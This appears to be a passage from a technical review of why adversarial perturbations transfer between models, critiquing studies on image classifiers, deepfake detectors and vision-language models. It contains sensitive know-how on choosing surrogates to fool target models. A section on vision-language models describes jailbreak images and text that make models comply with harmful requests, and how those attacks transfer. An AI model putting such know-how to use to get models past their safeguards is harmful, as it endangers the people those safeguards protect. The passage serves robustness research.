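Zheng and colleagues tested three models from each of two convolutional families, ResNet and ConvNeXt, and two transformer families, ViT and Swin. Of the 144 pairs these twelve models form, 12 pair a model with itself, 24 pair two different models from the same family, and 108 pair models from different families. The attacks were untargeted, with an L∞ budget of 0.03.

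Perturbations transferred at a substantial rate within every family. Across families, ConvNeXt perturbations transferred best to ResNet, which is also convolutional, but transfer was also high between ConvNeXt and the transformer family Swin. Zheng and colleagues conclude that architectural similarity does not reliably predict transfer. They propose Adversarial Divergence, which compares the models' successful perturbations, as a better predictor.

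Zheng and colleagues' evidence counts mainly against the broad division into convolutional networks and transformers, since models from the same family did share weaknesses. ConvNeXt's similarity to Swin isn't very surprising, because its designers borrowed many features from transformers. Zheng and colleagues assume that all twelve models have the same training data and objective, but these pretrained models may differ in training recipe.

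They also note that none of the twelve models withstood attacks made with its own gradients, and infer that success depends more on how well the surrogate matches the target than on the target alone. The uniformly high rates on the diagonal don't support this inference, because they are too close to the maximum to reveal differences between targets. Off the diagonal, the target can matter a great deal. Awad and colleagues tested eight surrogates against two ordinary models, EfficientNetV2-L and MobileNetV3-Large. Under attack, the accuracy of EfficientNetV2-L never fell below 38.9%, while that of MobileNetV3-Large never exceeded 26.25%. Before the attack, their accuracies differed by only about 11 percentage points.

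### Ordinary and adversarially trained models

Among the six models whose frequency maps Zheng and colleagues drew, transfer between ordinary and adversarially trained models was generally very poor, although all the models transferred well to the ordinary ResNet-50. With the DI2-FGSM attack, which randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, the best surrogate for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B. The ordinary ResNet-50 did worse, even though it has the same architecture as the target.

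Awad and colleagues reached a different conclusion about adversarially trained surrogates. They made untargeted perturbations with a budget of 16/255 on four small architectures and tested them on eight larger ones, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. The attack, MIG, follows integrated gradients instead of the plain gradient and accumulates them from step to step. The last two columns of the table use the average accuracy of the eight targets on unperturbed photographs.

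| Surrogate | Target | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy before attack | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 32.88% | 78.3% | 58% |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 26.58% | 78.3% | 66% |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 48.09% | 64.3% | 25% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 64.3% | 80% |

Awad and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes a model a better surrogate and could therefore make other models less safe. The effect is very large against adversarially trained targets but modest against ordinary ones, where the surrogate's architecture matters at least as much. Attacks from the ordinary EfficientNet-B0 reduced the average accuracy of ordinary targets to 22.8%, lower than attacks from three of the four adversarially trained surrogates did.

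The advantage also disappears for closely related ordinary models. Attacks from the ordinary DenseNet121 reduced the ordinary DenseNet201's accuracy to 8.45%, compared with 11.95% for attacks from the adversarially trained DenseNet121. The ordinary surrogate was also better for attacks from EfficientNet-B0 on EfficientNet-B7 and from ViT-Tiny on ViT-Base. An attacker who knows the target's family may therefore do better with an ordinary surrogate. The adversarially trained surrogate was better in 27 of the 32 pairs with an ordinary target.

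Adversarial training may not account for all of these differences. Awad and colleagues used ready-trained ordinary models from the TensorFlow software library, but trained the others themselves with their own settings. They attribute the better transfer to features such as an animal's head and legs, which integrated-gradients maps highlight in the adversarially trained models. A few maps are weak evidence for this explanation, for the same reasons they are weak evidence about why an attack succeeds.

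Both studies found that adversarially trained targets are much easier to fool with adversarially trained surrogates than with ordinary ones. They disagree about how well attacks transfer from adversarially trained surrogates to ordinary targets. Zheng and colleagues mostly found poor transfer, while Awad and colleagues found better transfer than from ordinary surrogates.

One possible reason is how robust the surrogates are. Springer and colleagues used ResNet-50 surrogates trained to resist L2 perturbations of different sizes. The table gives targeted transfer rates at a budget of 16/255 for attacks that maximise the chosen class's logit.

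| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Trained at L2 = 0.1 | Trained at L2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

A slightly robust surrogate had the highest transfer rate against the convolutional targets, and the rate fell as the surrogate became more robust than that. For DenseNet121, the surrogate trained at 1 did worse than the ordinary one. The best level of robustness was higher for ViT and for CLIP, a transformer trained on images and their descriptions. The transfer rate against adversarially trained targets rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust.

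Zheng and colleagues used surrogates trained at an L∞ budget of 4/255, and Awad and colleagues used 2/255. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the longest perturbations within these budgets have L2 lengths of about 6.1 and 3.0. L∞ and L2 budgets allow different perturbations, so these levels aren't strictly comparable with those of Springer and colleagues. Even so, Zheng's and Awad's groups probably both used surrogates that were more robust than the best level for convolutional targets. Zheng's surrogates would exceed that level by more, which could explain their poorer transfer to ordinary models.

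The attack budget could also explain part of the disagreement. Zheng and colleagues used a budget of 0.03, slightly less than twice the budget in their surrogates' training, while Awad and colleagues used eight times the training budget. A robust surrogate is hard to fool with a small perturbation, so many of Zheng and colleagues' images may have been only slightly past the surrogate's boundary, or not past it at all. Such images are less likely to fool another model. Djilani and colleagues' results with BASES fit this explanation, because adversarially trained surrogates did much worse against their ordinary ResNet-50 at a budget of only 4/255.

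The studies also used different attacks and targets, so they can't show which difference matters most. To find out, a researcher could train one architecture at several levels of robustness, attack each version with several budgets, and test all the perturbations on the same targets.

### Sixty deepfake detectors

Mamede and colleagues designed their experiment to separate some of these influences. They trained 60 detectors that classify a face image as real or manipulated. The detectors combine six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of training images. Each detector can serve as the surrogate for any of the other 59, which gives 3,540 ordered pairs. Because there are only two classes, an adversarial image that fools both models in a pair gets the same wrong label from each, and it is the label the attacker wanted.

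They perturbed 2,000 manipulated images at a budget of 8/255 with two attacks, CW-EOT and a version of AutoAttack. CW-EOT uses a Carlini-Wagner loss averaged over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise, and is designed to push each image a set distance past the surrogate's decision threshold. On average, 19.52% of CW-EOT's perturbations transferred, compared with 7.21% of AutoAttack's. The extra push may be one reason for CW-EOT's higher rate, as in the example of models A and B.

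Mamede and colleagues measured the effect of a shared backbone by comparing pairs of detectors that had the same backbone with pairs that did not, while holding each detector's pretraining and training images fixed. They made similar comparisons for the other properties. The table gives the increase in transfer rate, in percentage points, when the surrogate and target share a property.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
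|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training images | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

The small effect of the broad type agrees with Zheng and colleagues' findings. The other rows show that ranking these influences with a single attack is risky. A researcher who used only AutoAttack would conclude that the backbone mattered most and the training images hardly at all, while CW-EOT results would suggest that pretraining and training images both mattered more than the backbone.

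This is much better evidence than comparisons of ready-trained models, because Mamede and colleagues varied each property while holding the others fixed. But they trained each detector only once, so they could not measure how much transfer varies between training runs. Many detectors also performed poorly outside the kind of manipulation they were trained on, so some images they classified correctly may have been close to the threshold and easy to push across it.

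Mamede and colleagues also measured how often an attacker would succeed with the best surrogate for each image. They counted an attack as successful if either method, using any of the other 59 detectors, produced a perturbation that fooled the target. The average success rate was 96.37%. It was still 64.48% when they excluded surrogates that had the target's exact backbone or whose training images included the target's complete set of manipulated images. The remaining surrogates could share the target's pretraining, however, which was the factor with the largest effect under CW-EOT.

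These figures are so much higher than the average transfer rates partly because the attacker gets many attempts at each image. The 59 surrogates and two attacks produce 118 perturbed versions of each image. If each AutoAttack perturbation had an independent 7.21% chance of success, at least one of 59 would succeed on about 99% of images. The actual figure was 91.90%, so the perturbations tended somewhat to fail on the same images. Even under the stricter rule, the attacker has 60 or 80 versions to choose from, depending on the target's training images. An attacker who could submit only one version of each image, without knowing which surrogate was best, should expect a success rate much closer to the average.

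Low transfer from one surrogate, or even a low average over 59, is not evidence that the target is robust. AutoAttack's average transfer rate to the detectors was 7.21%, but when Mamede and colleagues used each detector's own gradients, it succeeded on 99.78% of images at the same budget. Nearly every image therefore had an adversarial example within that budget, and attacks computed on most surrogates failed to find one.

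If perturbations made on one model often fool another, and random noise of the same size does not, the two models share a weakness to that attack, at that budget and on those images. The transfer rate doesn't show why they share it. The source could be a common backbone, the same pretraining or similar training images.

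## Why do perturbations transfer between some models and not others?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a perturbation that fools one model also fools another. Depending on the explanation, they measure the distance between the models' decision boundaries, the angle between their gradients, the difference between their successful perturbations, or the similarity of their internal activity.

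A measure predicts transfer only if it can be calculated before anyone tests the perturbations on the target and it works on models that were not used to develop it. Other measures may only correlate with transfer in the models studied. Still others restate the transfer result, because calculating them requires the target's response to the surrogate's perturbations, which the transfer rate already records.

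### The gap between two boundaries

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, moved from an image x in a straight line until one model changed its prediction, then did the same with another model. The inter-boundary distance is

|D₁(x, d) − D₂(x, d)|,

where D₁ and D₂ are the distances to the two models' boundaries in direction d. For models A and B in the previous section, it is 0.417 − 0.4 = 0.017 along A's gradient.

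The researchers used three kinds of direction. A legitimate direction leads to the nearest test image of another class, an adversarial direction leads to an adversarial example made on the first model, and a random direction leads to a random input that the first model puts in another class.

The models were a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, trained to recognise handwritten digits or Android malware. Their boundaries were closest in adversarial directions and farthest in random ones. For most pairs of models and most directions, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to the first boundary. On the digits, the logistic regression's boundary was about 4 from the input in the legitimate direction, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 from that boundary.

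The average gap between two neural networks' decision boundaries, measured in the adversarial direction, was 0.32. It rose to 0.63 when the target was adversarially trained. The surrogate's boundary was 1.64 away on average, so a perturbation of length 2.27 would typically reach both boundaries, and the attack used a length of 5. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adversarial training did not move the boundary far. That may be true of this pair, but Paiton and colleagues found much larger shifts on CIFAR-10. The averages also don't show whether some images had an unusually large gap.

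Because the formula takes an absolute value, it doesn't show which model's boundary is closer. If the target's is closer, the gap can be large even though every perturbation in that direction that fools the surrogate also fools the target. The target's distance D₂ would be clearer on its own, since it is the size of the smallest perturbation in that direction that fools the target. This also means that the measure restates transfer rather than explaining it. It is more informative than a single transfer rate because it covers every perturbation size, but the tester has to query the target along the surrogate's direction to obtain it.

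Tramèr and colleagues also counted the mutually orthogonal directions in which perturbations transfer. If k such directions all have a cosine of α with the gradient, k can be at most 1/α², because the squared cosines add up to at most 1. A cosine of 0.2 therefore allows at most 25 directions. For two fully connected digit networks, they found an average of 44 directions that fooled the surrogate, and about 25 of these also fooled the target. For two convolutional networks, the averages were 15 and 2, although a one-step gradient attack transferred 68% of the time.

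Tramèr and colleagues derived conditions under which perturbations should transfer. A linear classifier that makes few errors must give the two classes clearly different average scores. Moving an image by the difference between the two class averages therefore changes its score a lot, whatever the classifier's weights. An attacker can compute this perturbation from the data alone, and it can also fool some quadratic models. But they also constructed a variant of the digit dataset on which a linear and a quadratic model were both accurate and both vulnerable, yet perturbations did not transfer between them.

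### Gradient alignment

Write g_s and g_t for the loss gradients of the surrogate and the target at the same image. A small perturbation δ raises the target's loss by about δ·g_t. The surrogate's best L2 step of length ε is δ = ε g_s / ‖g_s‖, so

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε (g_s·g_t) / ‖g_s‖ = ε ‖g_t‖ cos(g_s, g_t).

A white-box attacker, who uses the target's own gradient, would raise the loss by ε‖g_t‖. Gradient alignment, the cosine in the formula, is therefore the fraction of that increase that remains after transfer. Between models A and B, this fraction is 96%.

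A large perturbation can transfer even between models whose gradients are almost at right angles. If the target's boundary is flat and lies at distance r, a perturbation of length ε crosses it when its cosine with the target's gradient exceeds r/ε. With r = 0.84, the median distance measured with HopSkipJump on ResNet-50, a perturbation with an L2 length of 3 needs a cosine above 0.28. An L∞ perturbation of 16/255 on a 224 by 224 image can have an L2 length of 24.3, so it needs a cosine above only 0.035.

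The cosine also applies only to L2 attacks. An L∞ attack uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient, and the fraction of its effect that remains on the target is sign(g_s)·g_t / ‖g_t‖₁. The gradients (10, 1) and (1, 10) have a cosine of about 0.2, but their signs match, so an L∞ step transfers in full.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives the L2 formula and tests three measures: the size of the target's gradient, gradient alignment, and the variability of the surrogate's loss. This variability is the variance of the loss at a given point when the surrogate is retrained on different samples of the same kind of data.

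The main image experiment used classifiers that distinguished handwritten 8s from 9s. Surrogates and targets were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images, and the experiment was repeated for a total of ten runs. The classifiers included linear models, support vector machines, small neural networks and random forests, each in a simpler and a more complex version that differed mostly in how strongly training penalised complexity. A similar experiment used Android malware and let the attacker add up to 30 features to each program.

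For every type of classifier with usable gradients, the simpler version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. This comparison works only between classifiers of the same type. The more complex logistic classifier, for example, had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. Gradient size also depends on the scale of the logits.

Gradient alignment correlated significantly with the similarity between the perturbations made on the surrogate and those made on the target. This is nearly inevitable, since the best L2 perturbation of a linear model is its rescaled gradient. Alignment also correlated with the ratio of the target's error rate under transfer to its error rate under white-box attack. This is better evidence, because errors depend on whether the images cross the decision boundary. However, many of the surrogate-target pairs share a model, so a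 significance test that treated them as independent would overstate the significance.

Surrogates whose loss varied more between training sets produced perturbations that transferred less well. The simpler surrogates therefore worked better on average, and they did about as well when trained on only a fifth of the data. An attacker can measure this variability without access to the target, but can use it only to compare surrogates of the same type, not to predict which targets a surrogate will fool.

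Demontis and colleagues point out that an attacker cannot measure gradient alignment directly in a black-box setting. Someone who owns both models can measure it before running any attack, by computing one gradient per model for each image. Alignment could therefore be used to predict transfer. However, the evidence comes from two-class problems and small models, and the formula describes a single short step. On a large network with a curved boundary, an iterative attack may produce a perturbation that points in a very different direction from the first gradient.

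*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) links transfer to smoothness in larger networks. A surrogate trained to match another model's predictions had a flatter loss surface and smaller input gradients, and its perturbations transferred better. The flatter surface might help by keeping the gradient's direction steady from one step of the attack to the next. The smaller gradients can't directly explain the improvement, because their length cancels out of the formula.

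### Adversarial Divergence

Gradient alignment compares two models in one direction each. Adversarial Divergence, which Zheng and colleagues propose, compares the whole range of perturbations that fool them. It starts from an energy-based distribution, which makes a perturbation more probable the better it works. One way to write such a distribution is

p(δ | x) = exp(ℓ(x + δ) / T) / Z(x).

Here ℓ is the classifier's loss, and a smaller T concentrates the distribution more on high-loss perturbations. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large image, because it depends on the loss of every perturbation within the budget.

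Zheng and colleagues therefore approximate the distribution with a conditional flow model, which turns random noise into a perturbation through a series of reversible steps that depend on the image. The perturbation's probability density can be calculated from how much the steps stretch the space. For example, a step that doubles every value in one dimension halves the density. They train the flow to bring its distribution close to the energy-based one, using the classifier's loss on many sampled perturbations.

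With one flow per classifier, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between distributions P and Q is

D(P ‖ Q) = average of [log p(δ | x) − log q(δ | x)], over perturbations drawn from P.

Zheng and colleagues average over 100,000 samples. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical.

The divergence depends on the order of the models. Suppose only three perturbations are possible, with probabilities (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) for model 1 and (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) for model 2. The divergence is 1.24 from model 1 to model 2 but 0.58 in the other direction. This difference is useful because transfer is also asymmetric. About half of the perturbations drawn for model 1 have a low probability under model 2, while nearly all of those drawn for model 2 have a high probability under model 1. Averaging the two divergences would discard this information.

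Adversarial Divergence largely restates transfer. If both flows fit perfectly and P belongs to the surrogate, the average in its formula contains the term −ℓ_t(x + δ)/T, where ℓ_t is the target's loss on the surrogate's perturbations. Demontis and colleagues define the transferability of a perturbation as exactly this loss. However, Adversarial Divergence covers a whole distribution of perturbations instead of one per image.

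Any test of the divergence against the transfer matrices in *BlackboxBench* has to exclude the diagonal, where each model is paired with itself, because those entries can create a correlation on their own. Suppose twelve models have a transfer rate of 100% and a divergence of 0 on the diagonal. Off the diagonal, the transfer rate averages 30% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the divergence averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the two are unrelated. The correlation over all 144 entries is still about −0.66. A strong correlation over the other 132 pairs, followed by accurate predictions for models added later, would be convincing evidence.

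The result also depends on how well the flows fit. If one flow misses a group of successful perturbations, two similar classifiers can appear very different. A simple check is to train two flows on the same classifier from different starting points. Their divergence should be close to zero. Any divergence between them is fitting error, and the divergence between two classifiers has to be larger than this to indicate a real difference.

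The measure needs scores from both classifiers. At one query to the target per sample, the 100,000 samples would take ten times as many queries as *BlackboxBench* allows for an untargeted attack, not counting the queries for training. A tester with that much access could measure the transfer rate directly.

### Adversarial Sensitivity Maps

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, raise two objections to taking the cosine between full gradients. It doesn't work for defences without a usable gradient, such as JPEG compression. It also includes every pixel, even though adversarially trained models are almost insensitive to many of them.

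The Adversarial Sensitivity Map replaces each gradient value with +1 or −1 according to its sign, or with 0 if its absolute value is at most 0.00001. The similarity of two models is the cosine between their maps, averaged over 100 images.

The objection about insensitive pixels is not very convincing, because an ordinary cosine already gives small values little weight. The map gives every value above the threshold the same weight. Suppose the surrogate's gradient is (10, 1, 1) and the target's is (10, −1, −1). The ordinary cosine is 0.96, and an L2 step keeps 96% of its effect, while an L∞ step keeps 67%. But the maps are (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1), and their cosine of −0.33 wrongly suggests that an attack on one model would help the other model. The fixed threshold also makes the map depend on the scale of the logits.

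Wang and colleagues compared four ordinary and four adversarially trained classifiers. The similarity was near zero for any pair that included an ordinary model and positive between adversarially trained models. They also ran PGD with a budget of 4/255 and divided each transfer rate by the success rate of the same attack run directly on the target model. This normalised rate followed the same pattern as the similarity. Among the adversarially trained models, the transfer rate averaged 5.8% before normalisation and about 18% after it.

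Normalising the transfer rate, by dividing it by the attack's success rate directly on the target, makes sense when targets differ in robustness, but the result also depends on how well the attack works directly. Perturbations from the adversarially trained Swin-B fooled the adversarially trained ViT-B on 13.6% of images with PGD and 13.8% with OPS, an attack designed for transfer. Directly on ViT-B, PGD succeeded on 42.0% of images and OPS on 17.4%. The normalised rates are therefore 32% and 79%, although the two attacks transferred almost equally often.

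As with the frequency maps, any other property that adversarial training changes could produce the same match. The match also doesn't show that map similarity can predict which adversarially trained pairs transfer best. Because similarity is symmetric, it can't explain why transfer between two models depends on the direction. Between the two versions of ResNet-50, PGD perturbations transferred to the ordinary version on 5.6% of images and to the adversarially trained version on 0.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a surrogate with fewer sensitive pixels produces better perturbations because they are more likely to affect the target. This would explain the direction of the difference, but it is a separate hypothesis from similarity.

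They kept the perturbations small because they suspect that larger ones damage the image enough to fool models that share no weakness. When they made perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50 with OPS, the average transfer rate fell from 71.9% at 16/255 to 14.3% at 4/255. The drop alone doesn't confirm their suspicion, since a larger perturbation also goes farther past the decision boundaries of models that do share a weakness. Random noise of the same size would be a useful control.

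Wang and colleagues also made maps for purifiers, defences that clean up an image before an ordinary model classifies it. Many purifiers have no practical gradient, so the maps use random noise instead. A pixel value gets +1 if the purified output still depends on the noise, 0 if the output hardly changes, and −1 if it always shifts in the same direction. The signs therefore mean something different from those in the classifier maps and don't show whether two purifiers are vulnerable to the same direction of change.

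High similarity between such maps can also arise by chance. If two purifiers each have +1 at an independently chosen 90% of positions and 0 elsewhere, their expected cosine is about 0.9. The observed similarity should be compared with the similarity after shuffling the positions.

Perturbations made through one purifier, DDIM, had an average success rate of 80.4% across eight other purifiers and the undefended classifier. Every purifier was paired with the same ResNet-50 classifier, which must have helped, so an attacker who doesn't know the target's classifier should expect a lower success rate. Even with the same classifier, perturbations made through a simple averaging filter fooled the system with the DiffPure purifier on only 7.4% of images.

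### Choosing surrogates by internal similarity

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose testing a target model against transfer attacks using more than two surrogates, including at least one whose internal activity is similar to the target's and at least one whose activity is dissimilar. They hope this will cover more of the target's weaknesses than a set of similar surrogates would.

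Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two networks are. The tester shows both networks the same images and chooses a layer in each. For each layer, the tester calculates how similar the activity is for every pair of images, which gives one table per network. CKA is the cosine between the two tables after centring, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Cox and Bunzel suggest thresholds of about 0.55 for a similar surrogate and 0.35 for a dissimilar one, but did not test the method.

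The thresholds come from *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025), which compared 20 convolutional networks. The CKA scores for whole networks ranged from 0.32 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores follow a normal distribution, only about four of the 190 pairs would exceed 0.55, and at least half of the networks would have no surrogate that counts as similar.

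Klause and Bunzel found no attack for which CKA correlated consistently with transfer across all the networks. Some correlations exceeded 0.8, but Klause and Bunzel attribute these to small differences between the success rates. A second score, which compared only layers at similar depths, did no better.

They had more success with a decision tree, which makes predictions through a series of yes-or-no splits. It used the similarity scores and each network's number of layers. Its mean squared error was close to zero for black-box and Carlini-Wagner attacks. However, the average transfer rates for these attacks were 92% to 94%, with a standard deviation of only about 3 percentage points between networks. If pairs vary by a similar amount, always predicting the average would also give an error close to zero, about 0.001.

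The tree may also have learned to recognise individual networks by their number of layers. Klause and Bunzel set aside a random 20% of the data for testing, so the same networks could appear in both the training and test data. To test whether the tree works for a new model, they would have to set aside every pair that includes that model.

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attacks had transfer rates above 87%, the average success rate on the network under direct attack. These attacks search for the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate, so one would expect them to transfer poorly. The two rates may cover different images, but the high transfer rates still need an explanation.

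Cox and Bunzel overstate this earlier work when they describe it as showing that CKA is effective for estimating black-box success rates. There is little evidence that CKA is a good way to choose surrogates. Using varied surrogates is still sensible, since Mamede and colleagues found that an attacker with many surrogates can fool a target even when attacks from most of them fail.

### The same outputs from different representations

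Two networks can give the same output for every image even if they process the images differently inside. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to distinguish data-space attacks, which change the input, from representation-space attacks, which change a network's internal values directly.

Suppose a network's last hidden layer contains the values a and b, and its output is 3a + b. A second network stores the same values in reverse order and has the weights (1, 3), so the two networks always give the same output. Any change to the image therefore affects both outputs equally. But if an attacker directly lowers the first value in each last hidden layer by 1, the first network's output falls by 3 and the second's by only 1.

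In general, let φ(x) be the representation and w the output weights, so that the output is w·φ(x). The other network has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, which give the same output for any invertible matrix Q. If Q is a rotation or a reordering, the best L2 change to the first network's representation points along w. The fraction of its effect that remains in the other network is

(w·Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

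where θ is the angle between w and Qw. In the example, this is 6/10 = 0.6. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the average is zero and the standard deviation is 1/√H. With 512 dimensions, the remaining effect is typically below 5%, and half the time it goes in the wrong direction.

This example also shows a problem with choosing surrogates by CKA. If Q rotates or reorders the internal values, CKA stays at 1, but representation-space attacks may no longer transfer. If Q stretches one internal value a hundredfold, CKA can fall sharply even though every data-space attack still transfers, because the two networks give the same output for every image.

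Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. Perturbations to the pixels succeeded about as often on new networks as on the ones used to make them, or slightly less often. Perturbations to internal layers worked on the original networks but mostly failed on new ones, although there was some transfer at the first layer. The L∞ budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If these refer to the usual brightness scale from 0 to 1, the largest budget allows an attacker to replace the whole image. The high transfer rates for pixels may therefore be weak evidence about how well faint perturbations transfer.

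### Vision-language models

In a common type of vision-language model, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a projector converts these into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Two 2024 studies found that images that made one such model comply with harmful requests generally failed on others. By contrast, perturbed images often transfer between classifiers, and text that gets past one language model's safeguards can also work on others. Gupta and colleagues set out to explain this difference.

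Gupta and colleagues compared the internal representations of 100 ordinary images in several vision-language models. After the projector, no two models had similar representations. In the last layer, models built on the same language model had very similar representations. They conclude that a perturbed image acts like a representation-space attack, because each projector passes it to the language model in a different form.

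Text attacks, by contrast, had success rates ranging from 0% to 100% on individual target models. Each attack used two of 16 vision-language models as surrogates and was tested on the other 14. The attacks appeared to transfer better to models with the same language model as the surrogates.

Their experiments with language models alone also support the idea that alignment matters. They attacked the numerical representation of the prompt instead of its words. These attacks often transferred between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that differed only in later training, but rarely between independently developed models. The average cosine between representations was above 0.9 for the related versions and below 0.05 for independent models. CKA was above 0.99 for the related versions, but it also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs, so it distinguished the two groups less reliably.

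The mathematical argument does not directly explain why the images failed to transfer. The proof shows that any change to a vision-language model's input, including its images, transfers perfectly between models with identical outputs. If a perturbed image fails to transfer, the two models must therefore respond differently to images. The misaligned projectors may be the reason, but the cause could also be another difference that accompanies the misalignment, such as how the vision encoders were trained.

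Wang and colleagues found transfer between some vision-language systems. They changed only the vision encoder, keeping the projector and language model fixed, and perturbed images to make the systems answer questions about them incorrectly. Perturbations made with the ordinary encoder, CLIP, fooled systems with adversarially trained encoders at most 0.6% of the time. Between two of the adversarially trained encoders, FARE and SimCLIP, the rates were 11.6% and 11.8%, close to the 12.8% and 13.8% from direct attacks on those targets. Transfer would probably be much harder between systems that didn't share a projector and language model.

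The two groups of researchers also counted different things as success. It is easier to make a model answer a question about an image wrongly than to make it answer a harmful request in detail. A tester can't identify a detailed answer to a harmful request by comparing two labels, because a model can comply in many different words.

Gupta and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, score from 1 to 5 how much each answer helped with the harmful request, and they reported how much the attack changed that score. They also measured how probable the attack made a prescribed harmful answer. The two measures can give different results because some successful attacks produced harmful answers that did not resemble the prescribed ones.

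A judge's mistakes matter most when transfer is rare. Suppose a judge correctly flags 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A true transfer rate of zero would be measured as 5%, and a true rate of 10% as 13.5%. To interpret a low measured rate, a tester needs the judge's error rates, ideally from a sample that people have also scored. The tester also needs the judge's scores for the same requests without the attack.

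### Which measures can predict transfer?

| Measure | What a tester needs | Relation to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-boundary distance | Labels from both models along the chosen direction | Restates it in the adversarial direction |
| Gradient alignment | Gradients from both models | Can predict it for small steps, with evidence mainly from small models |
| Size of the target's gradient | Gradients from the target | Accompanies vulnerability within one type of model |
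| Variability of the surrogate's loss | Several retrained surrogates | Can help choose between surrogates of one type |
| Adversarial Divergence | Scores from both models on many perturbations | Largely restates it |
| Adversarial Sensitivity Maps | Gradients, or a purifier's outputs | Accompany it in the models tested |
| CKA | Internal activity from both models | No consistent relation across 20 convolutional networks |

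A useful predictor should also beat a simple guess that ignores the similarity between the two models. Suppose a surrogate's average transfer rate is 40%, a target's average is 20% and the overall average is 30%. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives a guess of 30% for that pair. If gradient alignment does not improve on this guess, it adds no information beyond the averages. A new target has no average yet, so the guess has to rely on the surrogate's average alone. A measure that works before the first attack would be most useful in this case.

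## Which experiments can show the cause of vulnerability?

A measurement can predict which attacks succeed without identifying why a model is vulnerable. For example, Dhawan compared flyvis, the fruit-fly model, with ordinary CNNs, using a pattern of stripes at a quarter of full contrast as the input. The smallest perturbation that reversed the estimated direction was 0.231 times the contrast for flyvis, 0.126 times for a CNN of the same size, and 0.212 times for larger CNNs. These results don't show that the fly's wiring protects the model, because larger CNNs closed most of the gap, and flyvis also differs from the CNNs in its recurrent connections and training schedule.

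Published image classifiers differ in architecture, data, training recipe and accuracy all at once, and comparing more of them would not show which difference causes vulnerability. If every model with smooth decision boundaries also had more training data, a hundred more such models would make the correlation between smoothness and robustness more certain, but the extra data could still be the cause of the robustness.

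To test a suspected cause, a researcher should change only that factor and predict in advance how both the diagnostic and the attack result will change. If only the attack result changes, the factor works through something the diagnostic doesn't measure. If only the diagnostic changes, the property it measures is probably not part of the cause.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) ran tests of this kind for several suspected causes in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*. They also argue that researchers should make the suspected factor worse as well as better. A defence that raises accuracy under attack may work for a different reason than its designers thought. Their explanation is better supported if making the same factor worse also makes the model more vulnerable.

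### Four accounts of adversarial examples

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argues that models are vulnerable because they behave linearly, so many tiny input changes add up to a large change in output. If a linear model has 150,528 inputs with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, shifting every input by 0.03 in the harmful direction changes the output by about 45. The same shifts with random signs would typically change it by only 0.12. The main evidence is that misclassified images form continuous stretches along the gradient-sign direction rather than isolated pockets. The linear account also explains why adversarial images transfer between separately trained models, which may learn similar weights.

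However, a linear model with many dimensions is not necessarily vulnerable. If every input supports the true class by 0.5, the attacker has to shift each one by 0.5 to reach the boundary, whether there are ten inputs or a million. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) describes research that constructed linear models without this vulnerability.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) raises another objection to the linear account. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and the path from an image to its adversarial version crossed more of them than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear account. That seems too strong, because a network is still nearly linear along a path where the slopes of the pieces are 5.0, 5.1 and 4.9. Measuring how much the slope changes along the path would be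 a better test than counting the pieces.

Tanay and Griffin proposed instead that the boundary is tilted so that it passes close to the data. Suppose the two classes lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the second input hardly ever varies. The classifier f(x) = x₁ + kx₂ is then accurate for any moderate k. But the L2 distance from (1, 0) to its boundary is 1/√(1 + k²), which is 1 for k = 0 and about 0.1 for k = 10. Ordinary test images would not reveal the difference. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) point out in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that this explanation rests on overfitting and calls for better regularisation, which nobody knows to be achievable for deep networks.

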